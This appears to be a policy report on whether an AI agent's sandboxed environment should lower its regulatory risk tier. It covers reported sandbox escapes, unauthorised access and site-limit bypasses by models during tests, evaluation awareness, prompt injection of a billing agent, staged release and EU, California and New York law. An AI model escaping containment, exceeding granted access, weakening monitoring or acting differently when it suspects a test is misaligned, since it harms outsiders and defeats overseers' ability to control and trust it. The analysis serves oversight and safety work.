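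GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network in all 12 runs, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). This result implies a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence, but only under the test's conditions. A real company might have staff who respond to alerts, and the public version of the model has safeguards. Breaking into a network is also a different task from getting out of a container, although both depend on finding flaws in protected software.

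The Anthropic result is more encouraging because Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding flaws. Pogorelec quotes a Mozilla engineer who says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of the previous version, Mythos 5.1, in searches of the code for Mozilla's Firefox browser. A model can therefore become less inclined to break out of a sandbox even as it becomes more able to.

Anthropic has since described an evaluation of this kind in more detail in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), which found that recent Claude models still reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases. The models improved mostly in what they did after reaching outside. A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), gives the share of scenarios in which each model used something outside without reasonable grounds to think it was allowed: 25.8% for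 Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models.

A low rate of misuse is therefore different from a low rate of escape. If a model often crosses a boundary but rarely does harm on the other side, the protection comes mainly from the model's behaviour. A company that claimed a lower risk tier because of such a sandbox would be getting credit for isolation while relying on alignment. Anthropic weakened these sandboxes on purpose, so the rates do not apply to properly secured ones, and it warns against reading them as real-world probabilities.

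When Anthropic told the models what kind of sandbox they were in and what they could not access, and instructed them to stop and report if they lacked permission, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68–96%. Anthropic also tried checking each command before it ran and giving the models a tool to report weaknesses in the sandbox. With all three measures, misuse fell to zero in five of the models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. Anthropic says these measures do not replace a properly configured sandbox.

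A more capable model can escape its environment more often even if it tries less often. If a new model tried to escape in 4% of tasks instead of 40%, but each attempt had a 20% chance of success instead of 1%, the escape rate would double from 0.4% to 0.8% of tasks. Monitoring that stopped nine out of ten escapes before they caused harm would cut the rate of harmful escapes to 0.08%.

The 4% figure also depends on nobody wanting the agent to break out. An attacker who redirects a billing agent, or runs a stolen copy of its model, can tell it to try.

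### Why isolation may lose ground

Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's testing was normal and that the industry had done the same for years. He thinks the important change is that models are now capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

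OpenAI's account supports him in one respect. The company had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident, but the models used previously unknown flaws. An inspector who checked the sandbox against a list of known problems would probably have passed it. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, describes the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as part of an industry-wide trend rather than isolated lapses. Anthropic reports a later case in which Mythos 5.1 got out of a sandbox during testing by an outside partner and read files there. The company rates the case as low severity.

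Models are improving so quickly that old assessments of a container become unreliable. AISI measures models' hacking ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks they can complete. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The previous November, it had estimated eight months. The revision raises the implied growth from about 2.8 times a year to nearly six times. Newer models have since done better than the February estimate predicted.

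If a company tested its container in January and kept the same tier for a year, the container might end up holding a model capable of attacks six times as long. An attack with more steps can combine several weaknesses that each seemed minor when the company tested the container.

Risk can also change during a single run, because a long-running agent can gain new access or tools as it works. Daniel Alabi, who teaches electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois, criticises OpenAI for relying on an assessment made at the start of the test. He argues that each time an agent gains access or tools, there should be a new assessment of what the model can do and whether the task should continue (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*).

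Companies also can't assume that only careful developers will have such models. In 2025, AISI found that models with public weights were six to ten months behind the best ones in hacking ability, and by early 2026 its figures showed a smaller gap. AISI does not know whether public models will match the latest jump as quickly. If they do, anyone will be able to run a model with these skills without the developer's safeguards.

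Some targets still withstand attacks by AI models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, compared GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on the easiest challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges above them. Isolation that is as hard to defeat as those challenges may hold for a while longer, though it would cost more.

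### Why better engineering may have been enough

Other researchers blame the way OpenAI ran the tests. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, told Scientific American that the system appeared to be "not particularly well sandboxed and not particularly well monitored". OpenAI had recently added monitoring that looks at an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step alone. Casper considers such monitoring a standard precaution and was surprised that OpenAI did not already have it.

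Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, points out that the agent combined several flaws and kept going, rather than inventing a wholly new way of hacking. He thinks letting it get that far was "probably slightly reckless in some ways". Although Saxe thinks the models have changed, he agrees that better planning could have limited the breach. He suggests that OpenAI should probably have air-gapped the tests (cut them off completely from other networks), though he did not know the details of its setup.

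Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests without escaping their environment. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had misconfigured the environment and it was online. A correction to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also notes that, according to Anthropic, its models did not "escape".

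This kind of mistake can go unnoticed for months. One of the four incidents took place in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. If the tests had been put in a lower tier because they were thought to have no internet connection, they would have been in the wrong tier from the start. A fairly simple remedy is for the company to try to reach an outside address from inside the container before each test.

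AISI had a similar problem in its own tests, although it had given the model internet access deliberately. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI no longer allows internet access by default in these tests. AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

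The engineering explanation is convincing for the summer's incidents. OpenAI missed early signs, left its monitors off and used fewer safeguards than it gave its customers, and it could have avoided all three. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI show even less about whether isolation can withstand a capable model, because nothing separated the models from the internet.

As models improve, companies have to prevent mistakes that they could once tolerate. A wrongly connected container is a minor fault when the model inside can barely write a program, but it becomes serious when the model can attack a company. Companies may also run out of obvious mistakes to correct. AISI's network had already been through the kind of review that critics wanted, and the Astra models still took it over, although they had extra access and faced no defenders.

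GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face incident but never succeeded against Zero Energy. This suggests that a well-protected design can stop a model that gets past a weaker one, though the two systems differed in too many ways for the comparison to prove it. The next generation of models then defeated Zero Energy too. Better engineering may therefore delay each generation of models without giving a company protection it can rely on indefinitely.

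Strong isolation is a more realistic basis for a lower tier in research than in most commercial work. OpenAI could air-gap a hacking test and still learn what it wanted to know, but a billing agent has to change live invoices, so a company cannot air-gap it.

### What would settle the dispute

The most useful evidence would be published failure rates for standard isolation designs, broken down by the capability of the model inside. For example, testers could correctly configure an ordinary container, a virtual machine and an air-gapped computer, measure how often models of increasing capability escape from each, and then repeat the tests with common configuration mistakes.

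The two explanations predict different results. If engineering failures are the main problem, most escapes should involve misconfigured systems, and the escape rate for correctly configured systems should stay low as models improve. If isolation is becoming less effective, that rate should rise with each more capable model. The answer could also differ between designs, and virtual machines might hold for years after ordinary containers have failed.

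Existing tests cover only part of this question. AISI published SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tests that anyone can run, and found that frontier models can reliably escape sandboxes with common configuration mistakes. It expects models to escape harder ones as they improve, and found that a larger computing budget can raise their success rate considerably. Results would therefore mean little unless testers report the budget they allowed. Anthropic's evaluation covers 26 sandboxes, from containers to virtual machines, but all of them are deliberately flawed.

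Companies' own records are weak evidence of whether isolation holds. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. But many of those models may never have had a reason to go online, and the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The rate also measures what models did with an open connection, so it can't be used to estimate how often a closed container would have held.

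Controlled tests would be affordable for a large developer. AISI put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run against Zero Energy at $168. If an attempt on a container cost the same, the roughly 3,000 attempts needed to show a failure rate below one in a thousand would cost about $500,000 for each combination of model and container design. The attempts would have to be independent, because agents that can share what they find do not provide separate evidence. Testers could publish the failure rates without describing how the models got out, and give those details only to the people who maintain the software.

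If escape rates for correctly configured designs stayed steady as models grew more capable, a rule-maker could assign each design a fixed credit. If the rates rose, the credit would have to expire whenever a company put a more capable model in the container.

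## Whether tests in a closed environment predict behaviour in an open one

A closed environment protects outsiders only while the agent stays inside it. A company whose billing agent did well on fictitious invoices will eventually want to give it real ones, and whoever applies a tiered scheme must then decide how much weight to give the test results. OpenAI's reviews between stages and the EU's gradual release of genetically modified organisms are both based on the assumption that results under tight control are evidence of what will happen under looser control.

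### Hostile input and new opportunities

A closed test environment normally contains only text that the company chose. On the live systems, the billing agent also reads whatever customers write, and some customers may try to redirect it. Suppose the agent handles every honest fault report correctly but obeys the hidden instructions in 10% of hostile ones. It would have a perfect record in a test with only honest reports. If 2% of live reports were hostile, it would mishandle one live report in 500.

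Testers can write their own hostile reports, but only using attacks they have thought of. Once one attacker finds wording that works, others can copy it, so both percentages could rise after release without any change to the agent.

An open environment also offers actions that the test did not. An agent in a sealed container can't pay a refund into the wrong account, because it has no access to a payment system. If it lacks a permission it needs, it may stop, and testers may conclude that it respects limits, even though it had no alternative. On live systems, the same agent might find an employee's password in a shared folder and use it to continue.

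### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice that it is being tested, which researchers call "evaluation awareness", and behave differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes how this could bias results in either direction. A model might behave well because it thinks testers are watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences.

In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked advanced models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models did better than chance, but the best of them did worse than a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026). Models also began to raise the question unprompted. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn of Apollo Research put the rate at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models.

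A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that when AISI asked two Claude models after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5% of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, recognised 45.5%. Spontaneous mentions of testing fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a developer who counted only those mentions would have thought that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

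The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions testing in safety tests and on ordinary deployment prompts. The rates were similar, except in a test of attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards. This is some evidence that the tests looked realistic, but the developer accepts that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple detector trained on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one deployment prompt, the detector would pick out the test more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. The detector may partly be picking up differences in style between the two sets of prompts, which weakens the evidence that the models recognise tests.

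Compared with other recent Claude models, Claude Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, according to Pogorelec's report on its release. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Monitoring the model after release may not fully make up for this because, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

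### What recognition does to behaviour

A model's ability to recognise a test matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. Hobbhahn describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. OpenAI also accepts that this awareness has already affected alignment test results.

Anthropic tried to measure how awareness of testing influenced Mythos 5.2, using tools that read the model's internal activity. In 43% of automated audits, this awareness appeared to shape a real choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong forum post by cheema (2026). The post mainly criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of whether awareness made the model's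 choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI studied long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable live use, a bias in the less expected direction.

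Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between test and live use was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

The two sets of findings are compatible. A model that correctly guesses that testers are looking for deception can avoid deceiving them, while a model that thinks it is in a test of persistence may push past a warning it would have heeded in real work. A company can't correct for awareness of being tested by marking down every good result by a fixed amount, because some tests make a model look more dangerous than it is.

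How well a test predicts live behaviour also depends on what makes the model suspect it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes cues in the task from cues in the environment. A very high-stakes request might look like a test even when it is real. If the model is equally suspicious of such requests in live use, the test is still a reasonable guide. An artificial-looking customer database is a bigger problem, because that cue disappears when the agent moves to the live systems.

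### Forecasts checked against live use

One way to remove artificial cues is to build tests from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took the openings of past ChatGPT conversations and had a newer model write the next reply. They estimated how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the estimates with its behaviour after release. They also applied the method to earlier releases. In these simulations, the models showed signs of recognising a test about as often as in live use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

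The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Tests made from deliberately difficult prompts were right in 7 of the 13. But for GPT-5.4, the method's estimates were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would be unchanged from the previous model.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use web search as a calculator. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

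This is a problem for tests of AI agents, because agents depend on their environment much more than chatbots do. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most connected with agents than for the rest. Most of the conversations were short chats, so they contained little of the tool use in which agents go wrong.

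### Realistic tests expose outsiders

The most realistic way to test an agent is to connect it to the real internet, but this makes the people it interacts with part of the experiment without their consent.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and in other cases got past restrictions on websites or on its own tools. US federal, state and local government agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July and September.

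A developer may take months to discover that a test has affected outsiders, as Anthropic did with the January incident. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it, but it paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access, real-time monitoring and a new approach to designing tests.

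These decisions protect outsiders but make the tests less informative. A test without the internet can't show directly how an agent behaves on live websites, and the model may recognise an imitation more easily. Better imitations would help, and Williams and colleagues report promising results with simulated tools, including for agents that OpenAI uses internally. Still, an agent that will work with the public must eventually interact with real outsiders for the first time.

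### Staged release

The usual answer is a staged release, which keeps that first encounter small. A company gives the agent a few users or tasks, measures what happens, and widens its access only if the results are good. OpenAI and Anthropic both release some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues recommend a graduated rollout "as in clinical trials" for studying how AI affects users' mental health.

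For the billing agent, the stages might look like this.

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the company measures | What triggers a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed container | Correct fictitious invoices | Wrong corrections, and how often planted attacks succeed | Any attempt to leave the container stops the tests |
| Live reports, no changes | Read real fault reports and propose corrections to staff | How often staff reject a proposal, and why | A proposal that follows a customer's hidden instructions |
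| Limited live use | Correct invoices for 1% of customers, up to $100 each | Wrong charges, complaints, and how quickly staff notice a mistake | Any leak of customer data, or clearly more errors than in the previous stage |
| General use | Correct invoices for all customers, within a cap | The same, plus kinds of failure nobody had listed | The same, or a breakdown in monitoring |

In the second stage, the agent reads messages from hostile customers but cannot yet act on them. If it starts to fail there, the company knows the input is the cause, because the agent's powers have not changed. Going straight from the container to limited live use would change both at once and leave the cause unclear.

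The company should set the triggers before the release begins, while it has no customers to disappoint. It also needs to be able to reverse the release. If it has already dismissed the staff who used to correct invoices, it will be under pressure to explain away a bad result.

Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks while it built automated monitoring, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Most of the training then resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed off until someone could review them by hand.

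Small trial stages often miss rare failures. If an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in 100,000 tasks, a trial of 3,000 tasks has about a 3% chance of revealing it. If general use brings a million tasks a month, the company should expect about ten such mistakes in the first month. The model may also classify a closely watched trial as a test, so its behaviour could change when the company relaxes the monitoring.

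### How much a clean record proves

The 3-in-n rule of thumb, used earlier for containers, comes from a short calculation. If an agent fails each trial with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, the solution is p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

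| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |

Sheahan and Carroll apply the same arithmetic to their sample size. With 100,000 conversations, they had a 95% chance of seeing at least once a failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations.

The bound holds only if the trials are independent, since running 3,000 copies of nearly the same invoice shows little more than running one. It also applies only to the conditions of the trial. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found that a coding agent seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of 4,990 public sessions, but in a share that rounded to 0.0% of 3,671 sessions at Transluce, the organisation that ran the study.

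If Transluce found no cases in its own sessions, the upper bound there would be about 0.08%. The public rate was more than 20 times higher. Both sets of sessions came from real work, so a bound measured in one live environment can fail in another. The company should therefore start a new count when the billing agent moves from the container to the live systems.

### Measuring the same agent in both settings

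Researchers could measure how well closed tests predict live behaviour by giving one version of an agent the same kinds of task in both settings and counting failures the same way. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison is an early example, and OpenAI is starting to track the difference between test and live results directly. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) also lists fixed tests, monitoring of internal use and simulated deployment among the company's methods, so OpenAI already collects much of the necessary data.

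If live failure rates stayed within a known multiple of test rates, a rule-maker could use that multiple as a safety margin. Suppose live rates had never been more than five times the test rate. For an agent with 30,000 clean trials, and therefore an upper bound of 0.01% on its test failure rate, the rule-maker would assume failure in up to 0.05% of live tasks. If the multiple varied widely between agents, or grew as models became better at recognising tests, a good test record would justify only a small, reversible step into the open environment.

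Researchers can't measure catastrophic failures this way, because they would need many of them to happen in deployment. They would have to study milder failures instead, such as an agent using a credential it was not given, and assume that serious failures follow a similar pattern. Outside researchers would also need developers' help. Sheahan and Carroll point out that developers usually can't share private conversations, so for an independent comparison they would have to publish paired failure rates or let an auditor calculate them.

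## Who declares, checks and updates the environment

A rule that lowers an agent's risk tier because of where it runs depends on a description of that environment. Usually the operator writes the description, benefits if the environment sounds safe, and can change the environment afterward. Existing AI laws mostly avoid this problem by classifying AI systems by their purpose and models by the amount of computation used to train them.

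### What counts as high-risk in the EU

An AI system can be "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act for two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws. Or its use may be on a list that includes recruitment and credit scoring.

Classification depends mainly on the system's intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the Act from late July, defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. It states the purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents.

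A provider could therefore specify that its recruitment agent is for use only in a sealed container. The agent would still be in the high-risk tier, because recruitment is on the list wherever the agent runs.

When the European Commission adds a use to the list, it has to consider properties of the environment such as what data the systems process, how autonomously they act, whether a person can override them, and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. A company classifying its own agent doesn't assess these properties. It can argue that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for example because the system only performs a narrow procedural task, unless the system profiles people. The company makes this assessment itself, documents it and registers the system in an EU database. For most uses on the list, the company also checks its own compliance, without an outside body.

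The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, would make it harder for companies to rely on their own descriptions. The law firm Paul, Weiss writes in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) that a clause forbidding high-risk uses is not enough to keep a system out of the high-risk tier if the company's documentation or marketing makes those uses feasible and foreseeable. Enzai, an AI governance company, notes that linked agents count as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together, so a company can't avoid the tier by splitting the work among them.

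Adding a supervisor does not change the classification either, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, because the system's purpose stays the same, but the weighted score for financial agents gives a lot of credit for human approval. The Commission's draft guidelines are not binding and were open for comment until 23 July, according to DLA Piper (2026).

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The final law kept a simplified version of companies' duty to register systems they judge not to be high-risk, although the Commission had proposed removing it.

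### When a high-risk system changes

A provider has to repeat its compliance assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Giving a recruitment agent access to email could qualify if it made the agent easier for outsiders to manipulate, unless the provider had already assessed the agent with email.

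A provider that wants to add tools later therefore has a reason to assess them all at the start. HSE similarly assumes that a chemical site holds the maximum amount it is allowed to store.

Responsibility can also pass to another company. If a company buys a general-purpose agent and repurposes it to screen job applicants, that company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider has to help the new one comply, unless the original provider had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

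### The computing threshold and the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion operations per second would reach that total in about 29 days.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack.

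The threshold works like a crude capability tier, since it does not depend on where the model runs. It is easier to check than a model's ability to find software flaws, but it measures the effort that went into the model rather than what the model can do.

Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties until a formal standard exists. A developer that follows neither the Code nor a standard has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. In May, OpenAI published a governance framework to match the Code and California's law. It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

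Under the Act, the Code's measures should be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. Isolation could therefore justify lighter safeguards, but the model would still count as posing systemic risk.

### Internal use in Europe, California and New York

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. An agent in daily use inside the company that built it is in service, so the exclusion covers only agents still under development.

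Testing in real-world conditions is an exception to the exclusion. A company that wants to test a high-risk system this way outside a regulatory sandbox generally needs:

- a testing plan that the national authority has approved (no answer within 30 days normally counts as approval);
- informed consent from the people involved;
- a time limit of six months, which it can extend by another six;
- a way to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

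The authority can inspect these tests without notice. The Digital Omnibus extended real-world testing to more kinds of product from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

California takes nearly the opposite approach to internal settings. Its law SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Developers of these models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, to which a model contributes, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

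The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

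If a developer spends a year using a powerful model only for its own research, the EU would generally exempt the work because nobody outside can use the model, while California would expect regular reports because internal use can itself be dangerous. However, once a model is on the EU market, the developer must also assess systemic risks from developing it, and California's rules on internal use cover only catastrophic harm.

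The Hugging Face incident shows the limits of both laws. The EU exclusion would probably have covered OpenAI's tests, unless a court decided that reaching outside systems made them real-world tests. If the model passed California's computing threshold, OpenAI's framework had to cover internal use of the model. But the known damage was too small for three of the four kinds of incident that developers must report. The fourth applies only if a model deceived its developer to subvert controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

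New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, following amendments that the governor signed in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the act's duty to report on internal use as matching California's. However, the bill text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows a schedule other than every three months only if the regulator agrees. The state's financial regulator also has broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

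| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Research and testing before release | Excluded, except in real-world conditions | The developer's framework must cover internal use | The developer's framework must cover internal use |
| Regular reports on internal use | None in the Act itself | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts |
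| Deadline for reporting a serious incident with a model | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

### How a help-desk agent drifts

None of these laws would do much about an ordinary agent that gradually gains access. Suppose a company buys access to a model and builds an internal help-desk agent that reads employees' questions and past tickets and drafts answers. Over a year, staff give it web search, then email, then write access to employees' accounts. The figures below are invented.

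| Stage | What changes | Chance of serious misuse per year | Damage | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | It reads only text from employees | 0.1% | $10,000 | $10 |
| Web search | Outsiders can plant instructions in pages it reads | 2% | $10,000 | $200 |
| Email | It can send what it reads to anyone | 2% | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Write access to accounts | It can reset passwords and change permissions | 2% | $5 million | $100,000 |

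The expected loss has risen 10,000-fold, although each change may have looked like a small convenience to the person who approved it. The danger can grow without anyone noticing, as it did around the fertiliser store in Texas.

The approaches to tiering would respond at different points.

| Approach | When it would reclassify the agent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's capability thresholds | At none of the steps, because the model is the same |
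| Singapore's access grades | At web search, when the agent first reaches an external system |
| TrustX rubric | Probably at web search, which connects the agent to an outside service |
| ExxonMobil's two-step rule | Probably at email, when the agent starts to act instead of only advising |
| Dayos' tiers | Never as a whole; each new action gets its own tier, and people keep control of permission changes |
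| Weighted score for financial agents | Perhaps never, because tools alone cannot lift an agent out of the lowest tier |
| EU AI Act | At none of the steps, because the agent is still for help-desk work |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | At none of the steps, because the company did not train the model |

Strangers can first influence the agent when it gains web search, and its search terms can leak data. Reclassifying it at that step is early, since most of the loss comes later, but a company that waited to review the agent until it gained write access would already have let it read hostile pages and send email.

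A rule based on access would miss other changes. If the personnel department used the original agent to rank job applicants, it would become high-risk under EU law without gaining any new access. The supplier could also replace the model with a much more capable one, which would not appear in a list of permissions but might cross a capability threshold.

### The incentive to describe an environment favourably

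All of these approaches depend on someone reporting the change, and an operator that saves money by being in a lower tier has a reason to delay the report.

Suppose a company saves $200,000 a year in tests and approvals by declaring that an agent's environment is sealed. If inspectors check 5% of declarations each year and detect every false one, the penalty has to exceed $4 million for a false declaration to cost more than it saves on average. If they check half of the declarations, a penalty of just over $400,000 is enough. A rule-maker who allows isolation to lower an agent's risk tier therefore has to pay for frequent inspections or set very high penalties.

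Penalties do little about honest mistakes. California and New York both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. The exemption is fair to developers, but the threat of punishment would not have helped Anthropic discover that its supposedly offline test environments were connected to the internet.

Outsiders also cannot easily spot a false description. The summaries about internal use that developers send to California are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Developers can redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years.

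This secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of a company's isolation measures would help anyone trying to defeat them. But it means customers and journalists can't do most of the checking, so regulators or auditors who can see confidential material have to do it.

### What logs can show

Logs are one way to check a declaration. Once the EU's high-risk duties apply, high-risk systems will have to record events automatically, including events that help identify a substantial modification. Providers and the companies using their systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can ask providers for access.

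One outgoing connection in the log disproves a company's declaration that its agent has no internet access. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) includes auditability and traceable identity among its ten principles for managing agents. Those two would let an auditor work out which agent did what.

Six months may be too short, though. Anthropic did not find its January 2026 incident until August, so a company that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the evidence by then. EU law might not have required logs of such a test at all, because of the research exclusion.

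A log also shows only the permissions an agent has used. If the help-desk agent has had an administrator's password for a year without using it, the log looks the same as if the agent had never had the password. If the agent can edit its log, someone who redirects the agent could have it remove the evidence, so the company should store the log where the agent can't change it.

### What an auditor could check

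An auditor can fill some of these gaps by comparing the operator's declaration with the actual settings. For the help-desk agent, this would mean:

1. Getting the list of the agent's credentials and network permissions directly from the systems that enforce them.
2. Comparing it with the declaration and the logs.
3. Trying some of the actions that the declaration rules out.
4. Returning without notice to see whether anything has changed.

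Current laws require only parts of this. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk and the developer's own safeguards, but it doesn't require the developer to let an auditor inspect the environment. If an outside body certifies a listed system under EU law, the certificate can last up to four years, and few agents are likely to keep the same permissions that long.

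The Digital Omnibus provides for stronger checks on some systems. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. Within limits, it can request information and inspect premises, among other things. It could check an agent that a large developer builds on its own model, while national authorities would remain responsible for the help-desk agent, whose model comes from another company.

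### Reclassifying automatically

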